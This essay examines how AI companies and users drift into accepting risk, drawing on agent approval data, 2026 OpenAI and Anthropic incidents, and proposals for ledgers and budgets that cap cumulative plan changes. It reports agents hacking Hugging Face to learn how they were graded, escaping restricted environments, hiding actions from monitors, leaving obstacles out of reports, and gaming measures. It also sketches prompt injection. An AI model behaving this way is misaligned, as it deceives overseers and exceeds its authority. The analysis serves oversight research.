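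Users may accept more because they have learned that the agent is usually right. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* analysed millions of interactions with the company's products. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Anthropic called this "a steady accumulation of trust". But it also noted that the product asked for manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people adjusting it to their preferences (reprinted in The Greek Courier under the same title, 2026).

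The more experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped watching. They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something looked wrong. This can be sensible, especially when mistakes are visible and easy to undo. It is less suited to gradual drift, because people often need a distinct event to prompt them to stop, such as the learner's protests in Milgram's experiments.

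The best evidence that trust in agents is justified comes from Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic found that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. We would not expect better results if people had merely become careless. But better models can't explain all of the growing independence. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, without the jumps at new model releases that improved ability alone would have produced. Anthropic thought that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements had all contributed.

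The evidence for trust is compatible with the evidence for inattention, because users may correctly judge that nearly all requests are harmless and still be poor at spotting the exceptions. A higher success rate shows that the agent does more useful work, but because it is an average, it is a poor measure of rare, serious harm. Each time users approve a request and nothing goes wrong, they become more confident that approving is safe, even if they did not read the command.

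### When software does the approving

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A second model now checks the riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. In the experiment with the testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. That is far better than the human result, but the risk of a miss still accumulates over long tasks. If an agent attempted ten such commands and the check had an independent 11% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one got through would be about 69% (1 − 0.89^10).

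Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to tidy up some code, for example, does not authorize overwriting its history. Sometimes the check treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one.

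Anthropic admits that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Reviewers may well check such a change more carefully than the testers checked a practice task, but they would have to stay that careful even after fifty requests.

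## AI companies approving one model after another

AI developers also approve whole models one at a time. Before a release, a company tests the new model, compares it with its predecessor and publishes the results in a document called a system card. Critics accuse the companies of growing used to known weaknesses, much as NASA grew used to damaged O-rings and falling foam.

### Rehberger's and Robinson's criticisms

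In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red, December 2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to companies that build products on language models. He objected that they let a model's output trigger important actions, although nobody can count on the model to follow instructions. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads the text may obey them. Usually nothing bad happens, so companies relax their checks and, in Rehberger's words, "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". In a short post about the essay, also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care before such an attack did real economic harm.

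A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety here than it was for the Shuttle, because attackers choose when to act. A year without attacks may only mean that few agents had access to anything worth stealing. The reward for an attack grows as companies give their agents more access.

NASA had put in writing that hot gas should not touch the rings. It is less clear that these companies had a standard to drift from. Rehberger's standard is a general principle of computer security, that software should not act on untrusted input without checks. Some AI companies may never have adopted it for their agents, in which case they accepted the risk from the start, which can be reckless but isn't drift.

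David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned around the start of October 2026, made a broader criticism of the company. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* gives the title of his essay in The Atlantic as "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson accepted that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI calls its method iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding problems in use and improving the safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his objection that this "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

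Robinson's main complaint is that OpenAI kept a way of working that had suited weaker models, not that its standards slipped. In a reply reproduced by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI largely agreed that practices good enough for the models of 2025 no longer prevent serious incidents. Similarly, the sensor on the 737 MAX became dangerous without changing. A reviewer who looked only for departures from earlier practice would have found nothing wrong.

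Another OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", defended iterative deployment as a massive success. He argued that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who regrets helping spread the idea, said companies should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise, but that releasing a model with known flaws may only get it to customers faster. By this test, a failure in use isn't enough to show that a release was wrong, because it matters more whether the company already knew about the weakness and what it expected to learn.

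### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds to what already exists. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues used the idea in a 2024 paper on models that anyone can download, and the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review first published in January 2025, also discusses it. Considering marginal risk is a sensible way to make a single decision. If anyone can find dangerous instructions with a search engine, withholding a model that repeats them prevents little harm.

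But this is a step test, and its current baseline includes every model already on the market. Suppose a company may release a model only if it raises the yearly chance of some disaster by at most 10% of its current level. After eight releases, the chance could have more than doubled (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14), even though every release followed the rule. If two companies take turns, each can use the other's latest model as its baseline, and each will have made only half the increases.

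The baseline can also move quickly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that in November 2026, OpenAI began general sales of models with cyber capabilities comparable to those it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. The two releases were not necessarily equally dangerous, because a model's safeguards may stop customers from using everything it can do. Still, a competitor could now cite the second release as part of the baseline.

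OpenAI's safety rules allow such comparisons. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The announcement would at least leave a record, but the final condition is another judgement about marginal risk.

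In February 2026, Anthropic made its commitment to pause development depend partly on its competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had promised a pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one company stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. That is a serious argument, and Anthropic made the change openly. But if several companies adopted the same rule and none had a significant lead, the rule wouldn't require any of them to pause.

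### OpenAI's incidents and pauses in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, critics could point to real attacks by AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, several of them during tests of the models' cyber abilities. The most serious was in July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

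| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face during an evaluation | Improved security and, in August, announced a two-week pause in part of its training |
| September | A research model uses a configuration error to get limited internet access | Paused training of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked |
| 28 September | News emerges that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two areas of safety | Dropped the planned October release |
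| 22 October | Two outside evaluators report weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems | Said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra is ready for release | Released it |

The September incident suggests that the first repairs were inadequate. Robinson pointed out that the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model off automatically as intended, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* ("Another senior figure leaves OpenAI and warns"). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

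The September pause supports that answer to some extent. NASA launched STS-113 before anyone had explained the previous month's foam loss, whereas OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and, during the pause, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and made its standard stricter by tightening its network restrictions, rather than accepting the damage, as the group does at the end of Vaughan's cycle.

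Outsiders can't yet tell how well the repairs worked. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

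OpenAI can therefore pause its work, but it decides for itself when to pause and resume. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number is partly due to diligence, since a company that searches its records will find more incidents than one that doesn't. Neither company seems to have said how many incidents, or what kind, would make it stop work for longer. Thiokol's 1985 history of O-ring damage also lacked such a limit.

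### Comparing each model with the last

Comparison with a predecessor did stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had become less honest about what it had or hadn't done. It had also become more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The model was more capable than earlier ones, and OpenAI had planned to launch it within weeks, but it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. If OpenAI had simply come to accept misbehaviour, it would probably have released the model.

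The release of GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later is harder to judge. Its predecessor on the market was still GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) compares the two. In the passages that Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports similar results on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model behaves as people intend. But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. For instance, it might not mention that it couldn't complete part of a task.

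This fault resembles the dishonesty that helped stop the release of GPT-6.1, though it may be much milder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 was not as good as OpenAI wanted at staying within its authorization and telling users about its work. That implies a standard, but outsiders don't know where OpenAI set it, so they cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or whether OpenAI changed the standard. If the next model's reviewers compare it only with GPT-6.2, their baseline will include the omissions.

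A more capable model can also pose more risk than its predecessor even when their scores are similar. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. It showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading checks on its written reasoning. Zvi concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

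OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) ("OpenAI found a blind spot in AI safety") reports that the company said in December that fixed tests help it compare generations of models and notice regressions, but cover only known risks, so it also has other AI agents search for misconduct. Test awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. In a recent OpenAI study, models that scored higher on a measure of "metagaming", a tendency related to test awareness, heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

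OpenAI could check for cumulative change by using a fixed set of tests to compare each new model with one from several generations earlier. The comparison would be reliable only if the tests still measured the same thing. If newer models increasingly recognise the tests, the comparison becomes less accurate as changes accumulate.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low", a worse rating, for its successor, Opus 5.5. It deserves credit for publishing the higher rating, whereas the O-ring summaries that reached NASA's headquarters often left out the worst news. But "low" still sounds reassuring, and nobody can add up a series of such words. More informatively, Asianet Newsable reports that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, 100 independent runs would have about a 78% chance of including at least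 one attempt (1 − 0.985^100), though ordinary work may give the model less reason to try.

### Precautions that companies never took

AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers an explanation that depends less on drift. It distinguishes alignment, which changes the model, from control, which restricts the model from outside, for example by limiting what it can reach. It argues that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI had not used them. On this view, the main failure was that OpenAI did not adopt these precautions, which could have happened even if it had not gradually got used to their absence.

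The September incident fits this explanation well because it began with a configuration error. The unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents found during the pause fit it less well, since no company can repair a flaw it doesn't know about. Layers of protection can still limit the damage, though. The newsletter does accept that controlling agents is an unsolved problem, and it calls for more research, legal liability for what agents do, and standards for how AI companies organise their work. It also admits that it was too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

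Missing precautions and normalization can still reinforce each other. A company may skip a safeguard at first because it is in a hurry, then take a year without a disaster as evidence that it didn't need one. The newsletter's outlook is more hopeful: early failures may be noticed in time. The agents' misconduct became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. It leaves open whether that reaction will change what companies do.

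On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Safety incidents had caused OpenAI's pauses, but Amodei said that none had caused Anthropic's training delay. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei promised to extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic was thus willing to accept a delay nine months after weakening its promise to pause, but it was no longer bound to do so.

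Amodei thinks such voluntary measures are insufficient and wants a law that would, among other things, require companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. Internal use has become more important because some of the newest models may never go on sale. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) ("New AIs are already too powerful to be released") relays an Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic say that some unreleased models are more capable and harder to control. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside their laboratories, but Anthropic told Axios that this would not remove the risks. A review that begins only when a company wants to sell a model would miss models kept for internal use.

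## How a staged AI execution regime could count changes together

A company that has approved a model still has to supervise the work it gives that model. If a single agent plans a task, carries it out and reports on it, the company may hear about changes to the plan only from the agent that made them. Eric Drexler's 2023 essay "The Open Agency Model" proposed separating these jobs.

### Separate planners, critics and executors

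In the open agency model, people give a goal to several AI models, which propose different plans. Other systems compare and criticise the plans to help people choose one. Agents built for particular tasks then carry it out in small steps, within time limits and budgets, and independent monitors guide any revisions. Drexler thought this suited large projects such as building a factory, where merging planning, management and auditing into one opaque process would be costly and would not really simplify anything.

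*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by the researcher davidad, sketched a related design. He noted in 2024 that his later programme, Safeguarded AI, had largely replaced it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) described agents for which people set goals, constraints and budgets, with checks at each stage of the work.

Separating the roles does not by itself prevent drift. Drexler doesn't specify which version of a plan the evaluators should compare a revision with, and the obvious choice is the current one. If stage four won't work as planned, the planner proposes an amendment, and the critic checks whether it makes sense after stage three, which may already have changed twice. The critic is then applying a step test. It also may not be very independent, since Drexler allows the same model to fill several roles.

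An agent can also have good reasons to keep amending a plan it would never choose afresh. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models the choice between repairing a plan and replacing it. Every change carries a penalty in the model, because supervisors and other agents rely on the plan, and a repair usually changes less than a new plan would. The agent may therefore be rational to keep making repairs until the accumulated "patch debt" makes rebuilding worthwhile. But the penalty depends on the distance from the current plan, so many repairs with small penalties can take the agent a long way from the plan that people first approved.

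A company could count the changes together by drawing on published designs, a few working systems and lessons from the human cases. Nobody seems to have tested the whole set of safeguards.

### A frozen plan and a ledger of changes

Before the first stage, the approver signs a plan that states its purpose, the permitted actions, the limits on deviation and what would count as finished. The company stores this plan as the original baseline, where the agent can read it but not alter it.

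How the baseline is stored matters. *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a problem found while building a platform for research agents. When the platform's tool would not freeze a document, a model saved the document again and labeled it as frozen. The platform now compares an experiment's settings with the frozen plan, item by item, before the experiment runs, instead of relying on the agent's account of the difference. The paper is a company's description of its own product and includes no benchmark, but the incident is a good argument for keeping the baseline out of the agent's reach.

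*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a similar check in an automated laboratory. A scientist approves the samples an agent may use, the number of injections it may make, the objective and a locked method. The software checks every submission against that approval without asking the scientist again.

Coding agents can work differently. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a user who accepts a plan in Claude Code also chooses how closely to supervise what follows, and one option switches the session to auto mode. The user can therefore approve a plan and reduce the scrutiny of later departures from it in the same step.

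The ledger records every deviation, including those too small to need approval. Software outside the agent writes each entry, which lists the change, the reason, the approver, the amount charged to each budget and the later stages that depend on the changed one. Tewari's formula gives the average number of stages that must be rechecked when a randomly chosen stage changes, including the changed stage. The average is 6.5 for a plan of twelve stages that each rely on the one before, and 2.5 for a plan of three independent chains of four stages each.

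*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) builds and tests a ledger that also traces where data came from. In the main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoices into a report and later asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what went into the report. The ledger shows the user's original restriction verbatim, along with the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one.

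Eighty volunteers judged requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. Those who saw only a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% for those who saw a full log in time order and 24.2% for those who saw the ledger. The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers did equally badly with the ledger and the log, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

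The evidence for automatic blocking is stronger. When the software behind the ledger could stop actions, one agent's unauthorised effects in 120 malicious runs fell from 52 to 6. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, compared with 104 without blocking. In a separate test, the software detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 20% when it lacked its accumulated record. These results come from scripted tasks and two small models, so the figures may not carry over to real work.

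### Two tests and four budgets

For each proposed amendment, the software calculates how much it would add to each kind of deviation, then applies a step test and a cumulative test. The monitor built by He and colleagues combines the two tests in a similar way. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has graders consider whether many separate unrequested changes have accumulated over a whole run.

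There should be separate budgets for permissions, money, data touched and irreversible actions, so that saving $500 does not allow an agent to delete a backup. Published designs already separate some of these. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes limits on an agent's tool calls, changes to systems, computing and spending. Budgets also fix a point where the agent must stop, ask for help or reverse its work, as *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points out.

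*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulation to show why the totals may need to cover several agents. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, while their company's limit on unrecoverable losses was $250,000 a day. When a price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, it was 48 times the limit. Charging each order to a shared budget before it was placed kept average exposure to about half the limit.

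The budget for irreversible actions needs a scale for measuring them. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a system that would give each of a military agent's actions a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). The software would add up the scores, and the agent would have to stop for new authorization when the sum reached a limit the commander had set.

A permission should also expire when the step that needed it ends. *CreepScope* (2026) reports a test in which agents that kept their permissions could still use many they no longer needed, while agents whose permissions expired with each step had none left over. The ledger should still count an expired permission, because the agent may have used it to copy data or change a setting.

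### When to look at the whole plan again

A re-review should happen when an agent has used three quarters of any budget, and after a fixed time even if it has used very little. The time limit is for approvals that outlast their reasons. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes permissions that remain available after conditions have changed because nobody renews or narrows them. If a scheduled check doesn't happen, Sahoo would restrict the agent to reversible actions until it does. That seems better than letting the agent continue as before, which would let a busy supervisor extend an approval by doing nothing.

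Some events should also bring the review forward. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that each approval list the changes under which it stays valid. A new model, a new tool or a move from testing software to releasing it could suspend the approval, even if the agent stayed within its permissions. This rule would prompt a review when a new model takes over a run that has already drifted, as in Menon and colleagues' tests.

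The reviewer should be someone who has not approved any of the amendments. She first sees the original plan beside the current one, with the total change in each budget, and writes down whether she would have approved the current plan at the start. She reads the reasons for each amendment only after that, and they may change her mind. This procedure comes mainly from the human cases, especially NASA's handling of foam damage. Drexler's independent critics are the nearest published equivalent. An AI reviewer should at least not be another copy of the planner, because a copy may repeat the planner's mistakes.

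The last safeguard prevents the company from resetting the count. Zhang and Zhang fix a ceiling on an agent's authority when the user grants it, and only a new grant from the user can replace that ceiling. An agent can earn more freedom below it through good work, but the company "fixes a bound that no performance can move". Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects then stay within what users authorized if an outside monitor controls every relevant action and judges its effects correctly. Extending this safeguard to a whole plan draws on Nunn–McCurdy. Only the original approver, or someone with equal authority, could adopt a new baseline, and the first one would remain on record.

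### Twelve amendments to a database migration

Suppose a company approves an agent's plan to move two million customer records to a new database over three days. The agent will copy the records, compare every copy with its original, and keep the old database for another 30 days.

The step test allows each amendment to add at most one permission, $300 in costs, 50,000 altered or shared records, and 0.2 points of irreversibility. The cumulative test limits the total added by all amendments to four permissions, $1,000, 150,000 records, and 0.4 points. Approving all twelve amendments would produce the following ledger.

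| No. | Amendment | Permissions added so far | Extra cost so far | Records affected so far | Irreversibility so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rent a faster connection | 0 | $250 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Read the billing system to find duplicate accounts | 1 | $250 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Correct badly formatted addresses | 1 | $250 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 4 | Merge duplicate accounts | 1 | $250 | 85,000 | 0 |
| 5 | Rent the servers for another day | 1 | $550 | 85,000 | 0 |
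| 6 | Compare a sample of the copies, not all of them | 1 | $550 | 85,000 | 0 |
| 7 | Change settings in the login system | 2 | $550 | 85,000 | 0 |
| 8 | Delete the oldest backups to free space | 2 | $550 | 85,000 | 0.2 |
| 9 | Send some records to an outside testing company | 3 | $550 | 115,000 | 0.3 |
| 10 | Keep the old database for 7 days instead of 30 | 3 | $550 | 115,000 | 0.5 |
| 11 | Convert customers' contact preferences to a new format | 3 | $550 | 155,000 | 0.5 |
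| 12 | Delete the remaining backups | 3 | $550 | 155,000 | 0.7 |

The step test allows each of these amendments, but it would have blocked them as a single request because together they would have broken all four limits.

Amendment 10 fails the cumulative test because it would bring irreversibility to 0.5. The company would already have had a warning, since amendment 9 leaves three of the budgets at least three-quarters used, which triggers a re-review.

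If the company also schedules a re-review every day or every six amendments, whichever comes first, a reviewer looks at the whole plan after amendment 6. No budget is near its limit by then, but she can see that the agent is merging accounts, which was not in the original plan, and no longer checks every record. If the merging has damaged 400 of the two million records, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 82% of the time (0.9998^1,000). She would have good reason to restore the full comparison before anyone deletes a backup.

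Without these checks, the damage could become permanent. Each deletion got a low irreversibility score because another copy still existed, but a week after the move only the new database would be left. Rebaselining would have allowed the same damage. If a manager had reset the totals after amendment 9, the last three amendments would have added 40,000 records and 0.4 points, and all twelve would have passed.

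### Cost, delay and plans that go out of date

The most immediate objection is the time this takes. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the ledger and 16 seconds with a conventional prompt. At those speeds, twelve amendments would take under seven minutes instead of a little over three, though real cases would probably take longer than practice ones.

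A company could also use the budgets to ask for fewer approvals by letting small amendments through automatically while the totals were low, as the laboratory does with submissions inside the approved limits. Reviewers could then concentrate on the re-reviews. Since users of coding agents approve nearly every request, two serious reviews might well be more useful than twelve quick ones. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats human attention as a separate budget, alongside money and risk. A company that budgeted attention would know before starting an agent whether it had enough reviewers.

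Stopping useful work is a more serious drawback. In Mohammadi's simulation, routine orders went through normally before the price alert, but only 14% of orders in the sudden rush after it did. Once the agents had used up the budget, later orders had to wait for the next period. Doubling the budget let more orders through, but losses then exceeded the company's limit in up to a third of runs. No setting avoids both problems, so a company has to decide beforehand which it considers worse.

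The original plan can also become wrong. On the second day of the migration, the company might sell part of its business and no longer need half the records, so making the agent follow the old plan would be pointless. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) proposes a partial solution for research agents, which is to freeze the rules for adapting the plan instead of the exact steps. The approver states in advance which decisions may depend on results, when the agent must stop and which changes need new permission. The system's builders had implemented only part of this.

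These rules cover only changes that somebody foresaw, so the sale of the business would need a new approval. Asking the original approver may take a day, but she can then judge whether the project still makes sense, which nobody does if the plan changes through a dozen amendments.

### Effects that no budget measures

Amendment 6 costs nothing, needs no permission and deletes nothing, yet it may be the most dangerous of the twelve. A company could add a budget for skipped checks, but it will not anticipate everything that needs a budget. This is the main reason to schedule re-reviews that don't depend on the totals.

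Even effects that have a budget can be charged at the wrong rate. Mohammadi tested charges set at half the correct amount, and losses exceeded the company's limit in 32% of runs with no sign of a problem in the ledger. Charges that were too high blocked useful orders, but people could see and correct this. Mohammadi therefore recommends charging an unfamiliar action at the highest rate that might apply. This doesn't solve the problem of actions that are more harmful in combination. When the price alert also made orders harder to cancel, the separate charges were too low, and losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs.

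Missing information has a similar effect. When Hossain and colleagues hid some of the agents' activity from their monitor, it detected only 64% of the cumulative violations. They had it report "unknown" when the record was incomplete, which is more accurate than treating the action as safe. But blocking every unknown reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. They suggest sending such cases to a person with a note of what is missing.

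### Agents that stay just under the limits

If developers train or select agents for finishing tasks within these budgets, the agents may learn to use nearly all of each one. This matters less for a cumulative limit than for a limit on each step, because if the company has chosen a total it can accept, an agent that uses 99% of it hasn't caused the failure the budget was meant to prevent. In Mohammadi's simulation, attackers who split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders got all of it past the separate checks, but only $459,000 past the shared budget, however finely they divided it.

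A greater worry is that an agent may learn to satisfy the measure without meeting its purpose. The IdeaHorizon Team required hypotheses to include a numerical threshold. When a historical topic offered nothing to measure, the model invented a threshold, under which a gap of 30 years would weaken the hypothesis and a gap of 20 years would refute it. An agent with a limit on how many records it may alter might similarly leave the records alone and change the program that displays them.

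Software outside the agent could classify its actions and decide how much of the budget each one uses, as Mohammadi proposes. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them within approved ranges, mainly to stop an attacker from exploiting them. In ordinary work, this would make it hard for an agent to plan honestly. Publishing the budgets and holding some re-reviews at random times would probably work better, because the agent would know its limits but couldn't time its changes around the reviews.

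An alarm threshold needs some tolerance too. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that a person examine a sample of the agent's recent reasoning if the agent moderately exceeds the threshold, and that the agent go offline for full validation only if it exceeds the threshold by more than half. This makes false alarms less disruptive.

### Overrides that become routine

Someone has to be able to override the limits, since an agent may run out of budget halfway through an urgent repair. But if a manager grants every override request, the limits have no effect, as happened with the O-ring launch constraint before Challenger.

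In Mohammadi's design, an override doesn't change the budget. The person who approves it opens a separate account for the exception, so the ledger shows both the ordinary total and the extra exposure. The design also limits the number of exceptions in each period. In the simulation, allowing up to 50 exceptions brought the share of orders completed after the rush back to 93%, but added $75,000 of exposure, or 30% of the company's original limit.

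The human cases suggest two further rules. The company should keep a separate count of overrides and show it to the original approver at every re-review. After a fixed number of overrides, say three, the project should stop until the approver either rejects further overrides or approves a new plan. If she often approves new plans, the first budget was probably too small, and the company should set a more realistic one for the next project before the agent starts work.

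## Who is responsible when no approval authorized the outcome

Suppose all twelve amendments to the database migration had gone through, and the company then found damaged customer records with nothing to restore them from. Each manager who approved a deletion could truthfully say another copy existed at the time. Nobody approved losing the data, but the customers would want to know who was responsible.

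The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of "many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. A long series of approvals makes this harder, because the people who took the first steps may have left before anyone takes the last.

### Individuals, sets of acts, shared projects and groups

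Thompson would still look for responsible individuals. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) restates his view that a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that she helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects many of the usual excuses. An official can't plead that someone else would have approved the change if she hadn't, because everyone could say the same and nobody would be left to blame. Ignorance excuses her only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. She can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

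Thompson admits that even after we blame everyone as much as they deserve, the damage may far exceed their combined faults. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that there is such a shortfall. One reason to agree is that blame doesn't have to grow with the damage. Two drivers who glance at their phones are equally careless, even if only one hits somebody. Ten people who each give a slightly careless approval may then deserve only a little blame each, however bad the result, but the victims still need someone to compensate them.

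In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. The victims end the day in agony, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit argued that each torturer acts wrongly because his act belongs to a set of acts that together cause great harm.

Parfit later raised a strong objection to his own answer in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988. He imagines that while the torturers are on holiday, a torturer's nephew presses the button once, when the machines are already half charged. The nephew is acting alone if lightning charged them and with other torturers if they did, but the victims feel the same either way. Parfit concluded that membership of the group doesn't explain what is wrong with pressing the button. He now thought it was enough to judge each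 act by its own effects, provided that people count tiny effects on many victims and small chances of a large effect.

This works fairly well for the warehouse floor. Suppose the floor will collapse during one of ten increases, each equally likely, and the collapse will cost $5 million. The first increase then carries a 1-in-10 chance of collapse, or an average cost of $500,000. If that increase is worth only $50,000 to the warehouse, the reviewer should refuse it, and she doesn't need a theory about groups to do so. But she has to know roughly where the danger is, and in most of the earlier cases the approvers did not.

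The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases responsibility on what people choose to join. A main example in his book *Complicity* (2000) is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference. Kutz holds the crew members accountable anyway, because each intended to do his part in the raid. The difficulty is deciding which project somebody joined. Boeing's engineers joined a project to build an aircraft, and none of them meant to build a dangerous one. The farmers who levelled limestone in the Burren had no shared project.

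In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be responsible in its own right, because its judgments can differ from those of its members. Pettit gives an example in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, in which three judges must decide whether to order a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or the defendant was forced to confess.

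| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

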